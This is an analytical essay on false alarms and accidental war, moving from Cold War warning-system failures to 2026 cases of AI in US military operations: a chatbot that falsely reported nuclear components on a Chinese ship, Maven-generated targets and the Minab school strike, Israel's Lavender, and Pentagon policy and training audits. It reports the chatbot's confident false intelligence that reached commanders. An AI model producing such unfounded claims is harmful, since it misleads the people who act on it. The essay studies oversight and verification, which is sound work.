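On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet missile launch. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected anything, and within minutes judged the alarm false. The incident matches the hypothetical case in which an exercise loses its label, except that these officers checked the original sources.

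In June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, twice in four days. This time the number of missiles changed erratically, and the displays at different headquarters did not match. Bomber crews started their engines before officers dismissed the first alarm. A failed 46-cent computer chip had caused the false warnings. To show that the communications line worked, the system continually sent messages in the same form as an attack warning, but with zero as the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

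After the 1979 failure, NORAD built a separate facility for tests so that it no longer had to run them on the live system. After the 1980 failure, it changed the line-checking messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning, and added checks for corrupted data. The separate facility could not have prevented the 1980 failure, which did not involve an exercise.

Independent sensors did more, because they could expose errors that nobody had foreseen. Suppose satellites and radars each produce ten false indications of attack a year, each lasting ten minutes. If their errors are independent, they will overlap about once in 260 years. At 100 false indications a year each, they will overlap about every two and a half years, so a tenfold cut in false indications from each reduces overlaps a hundredfold. But in 1979 the error was in the computer that combined the data, which could make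 several sensors appear to report an attack at once. The officers needed both separate sensors and a habit of checking them directly.

The record of these alarms also includes a count of harmless errors, which accident investigations usually lack. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart found that officers had to assess about 150 false indications of attack in the 18 months to June 1980. Four led to higher alert for bombers or missiles. The officers' checks evidently worked very often. But all of these cases occurred in peacetime, so the fact that none led to war is little evidence of how the same officers would have judged an alarm during a crisis.

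The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country feared retaliation. Just after midnight, a new satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alerts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing.

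Petrov was an engineer who knew Oko well, and he thought that the professional soldiers who shared his post might have passed the warning on. This is the best example in favour of educating operators about a system's limits, but we know his reasoning mainly from interviews years later. Even if he had passed the warning on, his superiors would have had to believe it and decide to launch, and nobody can say how likely that was.

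Some safety engineering is built into the weapons themselves. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons, so that a crew could not use one without a code from higher command. Later weapon designs made an accidental explosion in a fire or crash much less likely. A lock can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but not a president who sends the code because of a false alarm. Armed forces may also work around a lock that slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years the code on American land-based missiles was eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied this.

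### Safeguards that created new hazards

The political scientist Scott Sagan researched *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in the archives of the American nuclear forces. He expected to find highly reliable organisations, but he found dangerous incidents, several of which began with a precaution, and concluded that Perrow's theory of normal accidents fitted the record better.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it ring the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

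Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. The Air Force had turned the radar towards Cuba to provide extra warning during the crisis. Operators were running a test tape of a missile attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Test data had therefore produced a false warning 17 years before the NORAD alarm. The nuclear forces' investigators found the cause, but the lesson evidently did not reach the people who ran the later system.

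Sagan's most troubling example is a bomber that the Air Force kept in the air near its radar base at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could look down and report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968, the bomber on this patrol caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. Had it hit the base, the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, so a precaution against false alarms could have caused a very convincing one.

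The order that put Patriot's launchers on standby is a similar case. Each safeguard addressed the danger its designers had in mind but added a connection they had not thought through. Sagan could not learn from the archives how many attacks, thefts or false alarms the same safeguards prevented, because those left little or no record. His evidence supports testing a safeguard together with the rest of the system, as designers would test a weapon. It does not show that nuclear forces would have been safer with fewer precautions.

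### Whether any war has begun by accident

None of these accidents and alarms started a war. Quackenbush and others who doubt that accidental wars happen would expect this, since leaders still have to decide to fight. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that a government that attacked because of a false warning would think it was pre-empting an enemy attack. He found only three pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

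The Six-Day War began with false information. In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into Sinai, the crisis grew, and Israel attacked three weeks later. Egypt's chief of staff had flown to Syria almost immediately, found no sign of the Israeli force, and said so, but President Nasser continued because by then he had other reasons to go on. Correcting the error therefore did not prevent the war, although on one reading the war was still accidental, because Egypt might not have moved without the Soviet report.

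Most of this debate concerns wars between states. Andrew Szarejko (2021) looked instead at the United States' wars with Native American nations, in which junior officers far from the capital could do great damage. In 1854, a lieutenant took about 30 soldiers to a Lakota camp to arrest a man who had killed a settler's cow. The soldiers shot the chief, and the Lakota killed the whole party. The government chose to send an Army expedition against the Lakota the following year, but it is hard to see why it would have fought them then without the lieutenant's mistake.

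Accidental wars are rare, even under the wider definition that includes wars chosen because of an error. Events in the Persian Gulf offer some reassurance. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistakenly hit the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the United States accepted Iraq's apology. After the United States shot down Flight 655, Iran took its case to the United Nations and, about two weeks later, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq.

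In both cases, governments had time to find out more and good reasons to avoid a new war. A president who receives a false warning of nuclear attack has only minutes to decide, and may believe that waiting means losing the country's own nuclear weapons. The history of wars includes no case in which leaders believed such a warning, so we cannot use it to predict what they would do.

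## Incidents with AI now in military use

Fogarty had data tapes of what the *Vincennes*'s computers had recorded. Nobody has published a comparable record for the AI systems that armed forces use today. The public knows about their failures mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The details are therefore less certain, but these cases involve current software and people using it in a war.

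### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because a chatbot had misread intelligence about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

The United States was at war with Iran, and the ship was in the Middle East. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot concluded from public information and secret intercepts that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied this information, while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports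 that the chatbot drew on it. Engineers would need to know which account is right, because a chatbot that searches databases by itself could have retrieved intelligence about a different ship.

The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The report circulated widely, and commanders started preparing to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials reexamined the report and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its way.

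| Step | Link in the chain | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | The system errs | Safety engineering: tests on real manifests, and software that quotes the entry behind each claim |
| The analyst believes it | The user accepts the error | Verification training: reading the manifest, or asking someone who knows nuclear equipment |
| AI rewrites the finding as a formal report | More users accept the error | Safety engineering: a label that stays on AI-generated text |
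| Commanders prepare to board | The commander begins to act | Education: asking for the original evidence before aircraft take off |
| Officials re-examine the report | The chain breaks | This check worked |

The best chance to stop the error came when the analyst had both the manifest and the chatbot's answer. But reading the manifest might not have been enough, because many parts used in nuclear programmes, such as pumps and valves, also have ordinary industrial uses. An analyst who cannot tell parts meant for a nuclear programme from ordinary industrial ones has little reason to overrule a confident answer. A course on the general weaknesses of chatbots would not have taught that skill.

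The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot, but the officers who received the finished report apparently had no sign that a chatbot had been used to produce it. Verification training is of little use to readers who don't know they are reading AI output, and labeling the report would have taken almost no effort.

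CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot's error was a mix-up between two similar machine parts or a complete fabrication. No one has reported what training the analyst had. The incident would count against courses in checking AI output if the analyst had taken a good one, and in favor of them if not.

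The most useful detail to know would be who made the late check, and why. The armed forces can rely next time on a rule that requires someone to go back to the evidence before any boarding, but not on one official happening to feel suspicious. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which verification procedures the military applied. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

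One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about how China would have reacted, and a similar case suggests it may be too pessimistic. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, inspectors found nothing when it docked in Saudi Arabia, and China protested but did not fight. However, China had agreed to that inspection. An armed boarding during a war would have been much riskier, especially if the crew had resisted and someone had been killed.

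### What Maven did to the speed of targeting

The Maven Smart System helped plan a whole air campaign, whereas the analyst's chatbot was answering one question about one ship. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target, and proposed the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

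US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day.

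That pace depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range as well as on software. The clearest evidence of the software's own effect comes from the preparation of target lists. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

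When one stage of a process becomes much faster, work piles up at the next. Analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers still have to review each target, and if they take as long as before, commanders will be tempted to cut the reviews short. But thorough checks are still possible. If each took 40 minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 670 hours of work, or 84 people for one eight-hour shift, and a large headquarters could find that many. Staff can also check most buildings weeks ahead because their locations are fixed, and in this war the United States chose the day of its attack.

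Older test results suggest that such checks are worth the effort. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures, repeated by the Air Force Times, come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and the system has changed a good deal since. They also measure how well the software recognises objects in images, and the campaign's worst known error had a different cause.

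### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media put the toll at at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International put it at 156 people, including 120 children. In September, UN investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

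The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed it as a military site. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so only some of the facts are firmly established.

| | Well established | Alleged by unnamed officials | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017 | An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Why several later reviews left the record unchanged |
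| AI | Centcom used Maven in the campaign | The site emerged from Maven as a recommended target for the first day, and some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Whether commanders would have chosen the site without Maven |
| Human checking | Centcom's commander says that people make the final decision to strike | Commanders bypassed warnings that records were out of date | Who looked at recent images of this site, if anyone did |

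The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no published account shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Software passed on an error that people had made years earlier and failed to correct. Soon after the strike, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources considered the fault entirely human.

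The later accounts are harder to reconcile. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes databases that carried warnings about out-of-date intelligence and senior commanders who bypassed those warnings. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to produce targets for the start of the war.

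Both accounts may be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. If staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, one sentence of instruction could have corrected them, much as an order to restart the computer would have helped the Patriot battery at Dhahran. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, they already knew about the problem, so teaching them about the limits of AI would have added little. A rule against striking a site on an expired record would have done more.

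Such a rule would have taken a lot of staff time, but it would have been workable. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target records there, and the critical ones took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The article also describes target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. Pentagon doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reportedly did vet targets before the war. Either it left out the school, or its reviewers missed a football pitch and painted walls that were visible in a 2018 satellite image.

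No one from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site either, after deep cuts to their staff and a decision to keep them out of the planning. Investigators could not say whether such a review would have caught the error.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some. This is an improvement, but it also gives staff more reason to hold the belief that misled some of them before.

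American forces made similar mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on a misidentified group in 2021 that killed ten. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a better comparison for the risk of a new war. The United States meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The bombs killed three Chinese citizens. An intelligence officer had told colleagues of doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. China broke off military talks, the United States apologised and paid compensation, and the two countries did not fight. A system that proposed ten times as many targets from the same records would produce about ten times as many such errors,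 unless people or software checked the targets better.

Commanders have had little chance to learn from Minab. Cohen reports that by early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. His sources also said that only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, while other commanders were still choosing targets in the same war. One American official said nothing was missing, because the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

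### Lavender, and errors that commanders accept

A wrong target can get past a human reviewer through overreliance on the system, or because commanders know how often the system is wrong and accept that error rate. The competing accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, disagree partly about which of these happened.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. He reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts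 had to examine every target independently.

Abraham's sources also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then received permission to use the lists widely. On this account, the army had measured an error rate of about one in ten and accepted it. The twenty-second reviews would then not be a sign of automation bias, because the officers did not overestimate Lavender, and a course on the limits of AI would have told them something they already knew.

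The quick check of a target's sex could have removed only a few of these errors. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and one of the ten is a woman. Rejecting her leaves nine errors among 99 names, so the error rate falls from 10 to 9.1 per cent. Giving the reviewer 20 minutes would not lower it further if the reviewer still checked only the person's sex.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on how "militant" was defined. According to one of Abraham's sources, the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked some misidentifications as correct.

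Outsiders cannot be sure which account is accurate, because they cannot inspect the system or the orders. A log of how long officers spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how many names they rejected would help a great deal. If the system was wrong about one name in ten and officers rejected far fewer than that, they were approving most of its errors, whatever the rules required.

Lavender was used in a war that had already begun, and the people it misidentified had no army that could start another. An army that got used to one error in ten in that war could not safely accept the same error rate in a crisis with a nuclear power, where misidentifying a single ship might start a war.

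### What Congress has asked

On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN's story about the ship, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing that addressed the speed of military AI. The commission is a body of the US House of Representatives that studies human rights but does not write laws. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

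Approving a target is different from checking it. One commander approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleep, would have about 86 seconds for each. He could still make good decisions if a large staff had examined the evidence beforehand. Even with an hour for each target, he could make bad ones if everyone had relied on the same outdated record. Inspectors could find out whether staff are examining the evidence or relying on old records by planting false targets in an exercise run at the pace of the Iran campaign.

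Later that month the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give their inspectors general full access to investigate the ship and the school. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures with AI targeting. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Their letter relies on press reports, as does a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), in which senators demanded the complete Minab investigation.

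The September letter also argues that good professional standards should keep AI errors out of every intelligence report. That goal is understandable, but if an agency treats every error as a scandal, its analysts may stop reporting the errors they catch, and the inspectors would need those reports.

No findings from these investigations appear to have been published. In a letter to the defence secretary, Crow and Warren cite an inspector general's evaluation of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, but it dates from May 2026, months before the senators' request. The inquiry into Minab was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Six days later, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing on how the administration uses AI to inform military operations, including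 what records it keeps, according to Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026).

### Why the incidents give no error rate

The ship and school incidents show that errors that AI-assisted work introduces or fails to catch have reached military operations. The ship incident also shows that a late check can succeed. Estimating an error rate would require counting both uses and errors, including errors that were caught.

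A rough count of uses exists for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used it and had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Assuming 30 million prompts, the rate of serious errors would be one in 30 million if the error involving the ship was the only one, or one in 100,000 if there were 299 others that nobody disclosed. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number. Nobody knows whether the analyst was using GenAI.mil.

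One success and one failure also can't show how often checks work, because the public record is incomplete. A missile strike on a school is very hard to hide, but when an analyst spots a chatbot's mistake and deletes it, journalists have nothing to report. This probably makes checks look worse than they are. Other errors make checks look better because nobody discovers them. If a strike kills a man whom software wrongly labelled a militant, the army may record him as a militant and never learn of its mistake.

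Goldwater and Hart could count the false indications of nuclear attack because the warning centres had kept records. Armed forces could keep similar records for AI by logging each AI-assisted report, any errors found in it, and how far those errors were passed on.

They could also estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose two analysts separately check the same 1,000 reports. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 20, including ten that the first also found. The second analyst found a third of the errors the first had found, and if she found about a third of all errors, there were around 60. Together the two found 40, which leaves about 20 undetected. The true number would be higher if some errors were hard for everyone to see, for example because both analysts used the same outdated database.

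## What armed forces have chosen to do: policy, training and testing records

Armed forces reveal few of their AI errors, but they publish policies, course requirements and staff numbers, and auditors check some of these. If a policy changes while the technology and the rivals stay much the same, human choice probably caused the change. The records can also show whether armed forces provided the education, training and safety work they promised.

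### How American policy changed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic tests, and training that teaches operators what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, after a decade in which computers had become able to recognise objects in photographs and write fluent English, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version did not radically change the policy.

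In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for "Responsible AI", with 64 lines of effort in areas such as oversight, testing and staff. The plan was meant to speed up adoption as well as make AI safer, since soldiers are more willing to use tools they trust. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), also told security agencies both to use AI and to manage its risks. A framework issued with the memorandum banned some uses, including taking people out of the decisions by which a president starts or ends the use of nuclear weapons.

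The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, shifted the emphasis to speed. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The nuclear principle partly survives because Congress had put a similar one into the defence act of December 2024, but that provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

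AI improved quickly between 2022 and 2026, which may explain why officials rewrote their policies. It does not explain the direction they took, since more capable models are as good a reason for more testing as for less. Both administrations worried about falling behind China, but one treated safety work as a way to adopt AI faster and the other treated much of it as an obstacle. This difference is good evidence that the policies were chosen, although only by a handful of people at the top.

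The June memorandum still includes versions of all three of Schneider's measures. It gave officials 120 days to create an AI curriculum covering the technology's limitations and to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also told agencies to fund research on reliability and control. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to keep their use of AI consistent with people's rights.

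Trump also ordered an update of the weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the existing directive contains no testing protocols specific to AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would fill a large gap. The directive does not class a Tomahawk missile as an autonomous weapon, so its special review probably did not apply to the software that proposed targets for Tomahawks in Iran.

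### The case against delay

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. He ordered the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer compared calls to slow AI development to unilateral disarmament.

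This argument is most convincing for defence against drones. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new system would halve that. A three-month safety review would then mean three more deaths, and is worth having only if it prevents something worse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. Under the order, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which includes being trained. The order seems a sensible way to save time.

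The argument is weaker for a program that drafts reports, because a month's delay wastes only staff time. It is weakest where one error could start a war, because the harm could be far greater than the benefit of a month's use. The January strategy applies the same rule to all of these uses.

The 30-day target is also hard to combine with careful testing. Confirming an error rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 error-free trials, which would mean 1,000 a day for a month, leaving no time for repairs. A computer could run those trials if someone had already prepared the right answers, but the trials would not show how officers would respond to the new model's mistakes. Frequent updates also make users' experience less useful, because an analyst who has learned that the software misreads night images may be wrong about the next version.

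On the other hand, Hegseth wants developers to give operators software and gather their feedback within days, which is close to what Ding recommended after studying Aegis and Patriot. Whether this makes the software safer depends partly on what the department measures. Under the strategy, it must measure deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and these measures will largely decide future funding. The unclassified text does not require anyone to count errors or near misses. A program manager whose budget depends on usage has little reason to support a training course that makes people use the program less.

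### What became of the 2022 plan

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits government departments for Congress. Its review *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examined how far the Pentagon had carried out the Responsible AI plan. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan began.

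The other 35 may not be working safeguards. One of the first that the Pentagon completed was for each part of the department to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is a reasonable start but does not involve testing any software.

The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI division in 2023. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill the rest while restructuring the division. Its working council, where parts of the department discuss problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO linked the pause to competing work, some of which was about AI risk. Officials from four parts of the department said that working together could have helped with problems they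 met during those months.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, in a survey that ran from June to August 2025.

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Applying the principle on governance | 10 had taken at least one step |
| An oversight body, set up or begun in guidance | 9 had one |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
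| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Project requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 said there were none |

The four projects that had identified no risks may be more worrying than the six that had, because nobody may have looked for risks in some of them. Others may be harmless, or too new for anyone to have studied their use. The three "don't know" answers matter because monitoring is how an army would discover that a system has become less accurate since its tests.

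GAO warned that the ten projects it selected cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects and probably had more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects.

It is hard to blame all this on the January 2026 strategy, because the survey ended five months before Hegseth signed it and the council stopped meeting while Biden was still president. The Pentagon left much safety work undone even under the earlier policy, which favoured that work. A promise in a policy document is therefore weak evidence that anyone will carry it out, whichever administration writes it.

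KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* adds that officials wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. The division with seven empty posts helps manage education about those guidelines. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon has also not acted on an older recommendation to decide who should identify its AI workforce and by when. Until it identifies that workforce, it will have trouble telling who most needs training.

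The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the review appeared.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying some of its work was redundant. The board that removes blockers cannot waive the tests the law requires for major weapons, but fewer people now check those tests. Much AI software, such as a rented chatbot, probably never reaches the office.

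*Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the department has given officials more power to waive rules while losing the experienced staff who could judge when a waiver is safe. Testing need not delay weapons, however. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier GAO review that made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's approach to testing so that troops could get weapons faster.

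In September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could help testers learn quickly from soldiers, but the people responsible for getting weapons to the front would also judge whether those weapons were ready. Congress tried to remove this conflict of interest in 1983.

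The Pentagon has made stricter rules for AI in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. The Pentagon adopted this instruction in the same year as the strategy that put speed first. Nothing about the technology prevents officials from writing a similar rule for intelligence reports.

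### Two million users and a 45-minute course

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. DefenseScoop reported concerns at the time about an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before the launch. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that the Pentagon made GenAI.mil mandatory and set up a task force to speed its adoption.

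By late May 2026, 1.3 million people had entered more than 57 million prompts into the Pentagon's GenAI.mil chatbot, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts each, or two a week, which gives the average user little chance to learn from experience when the chatbot is wrong. In September, more than two million people used it in a single week.

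The Department of War offered all employees free training, which it said was designed to build confidence in using AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a conference in June that 50,000 people had signed up. That is equal to about 4 per cent of the number who had used GenAI.mil by late May, though some people may have learned from other courses. Michael also said that there was "risk in everything" but that GenAI.mil had guardrails. NGAUS, the National Guard's association, reports that the Guard is doing its training state by state.

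The Marine Corps has gone furthest in making training compulsory. Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026) describes an online course that every Marine, including reservists, must finish by 31 December 2026. The 45-minute course consists of interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy and uses of AI. A spokesman said it covers "responsible use considerations" and promotes awareness rather than technical expertise. The Corps is also developing intermediate and advanced courses.

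This looks more like general education than verification training. The French pupils' workshop lasted two hours, and flawed advice still misled the Pakistani doctors after a 20-hour course. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve describes how people change as they learn, a short introduction may even make some beginners more willing to follow a machine.

The purpose of the training matters as well as its length. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, says training drives adoption by answering questions and making people comfortable with the technology. That helps a Marine who refuses to use a good tool, but not one who already pastes the chatbot's answers into reports and may be the bigger danger. Most people use GenAI.mil for paperwork, which is riskier than it sounds, since the mistake about the Chinese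 ship's cargo also reached commanders through paperwork.

No service appears to have published a measurement of its users' judgement after such a course. The Marine Corps could do this at unusually low cost, because some 200,000 people have to take the same course online. It could randomly assign 1,000 Marines to review a set of chatbot answers with planted errors before the course and another 1,000 to review the same set afterwards. The Corps would learn more about its training from this comparison than from counting completed courses. If Marines normally accept half of the errors, groups of that size would probably be large enough to detect a fall to 44 per cent.

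### How much choice a supplier has

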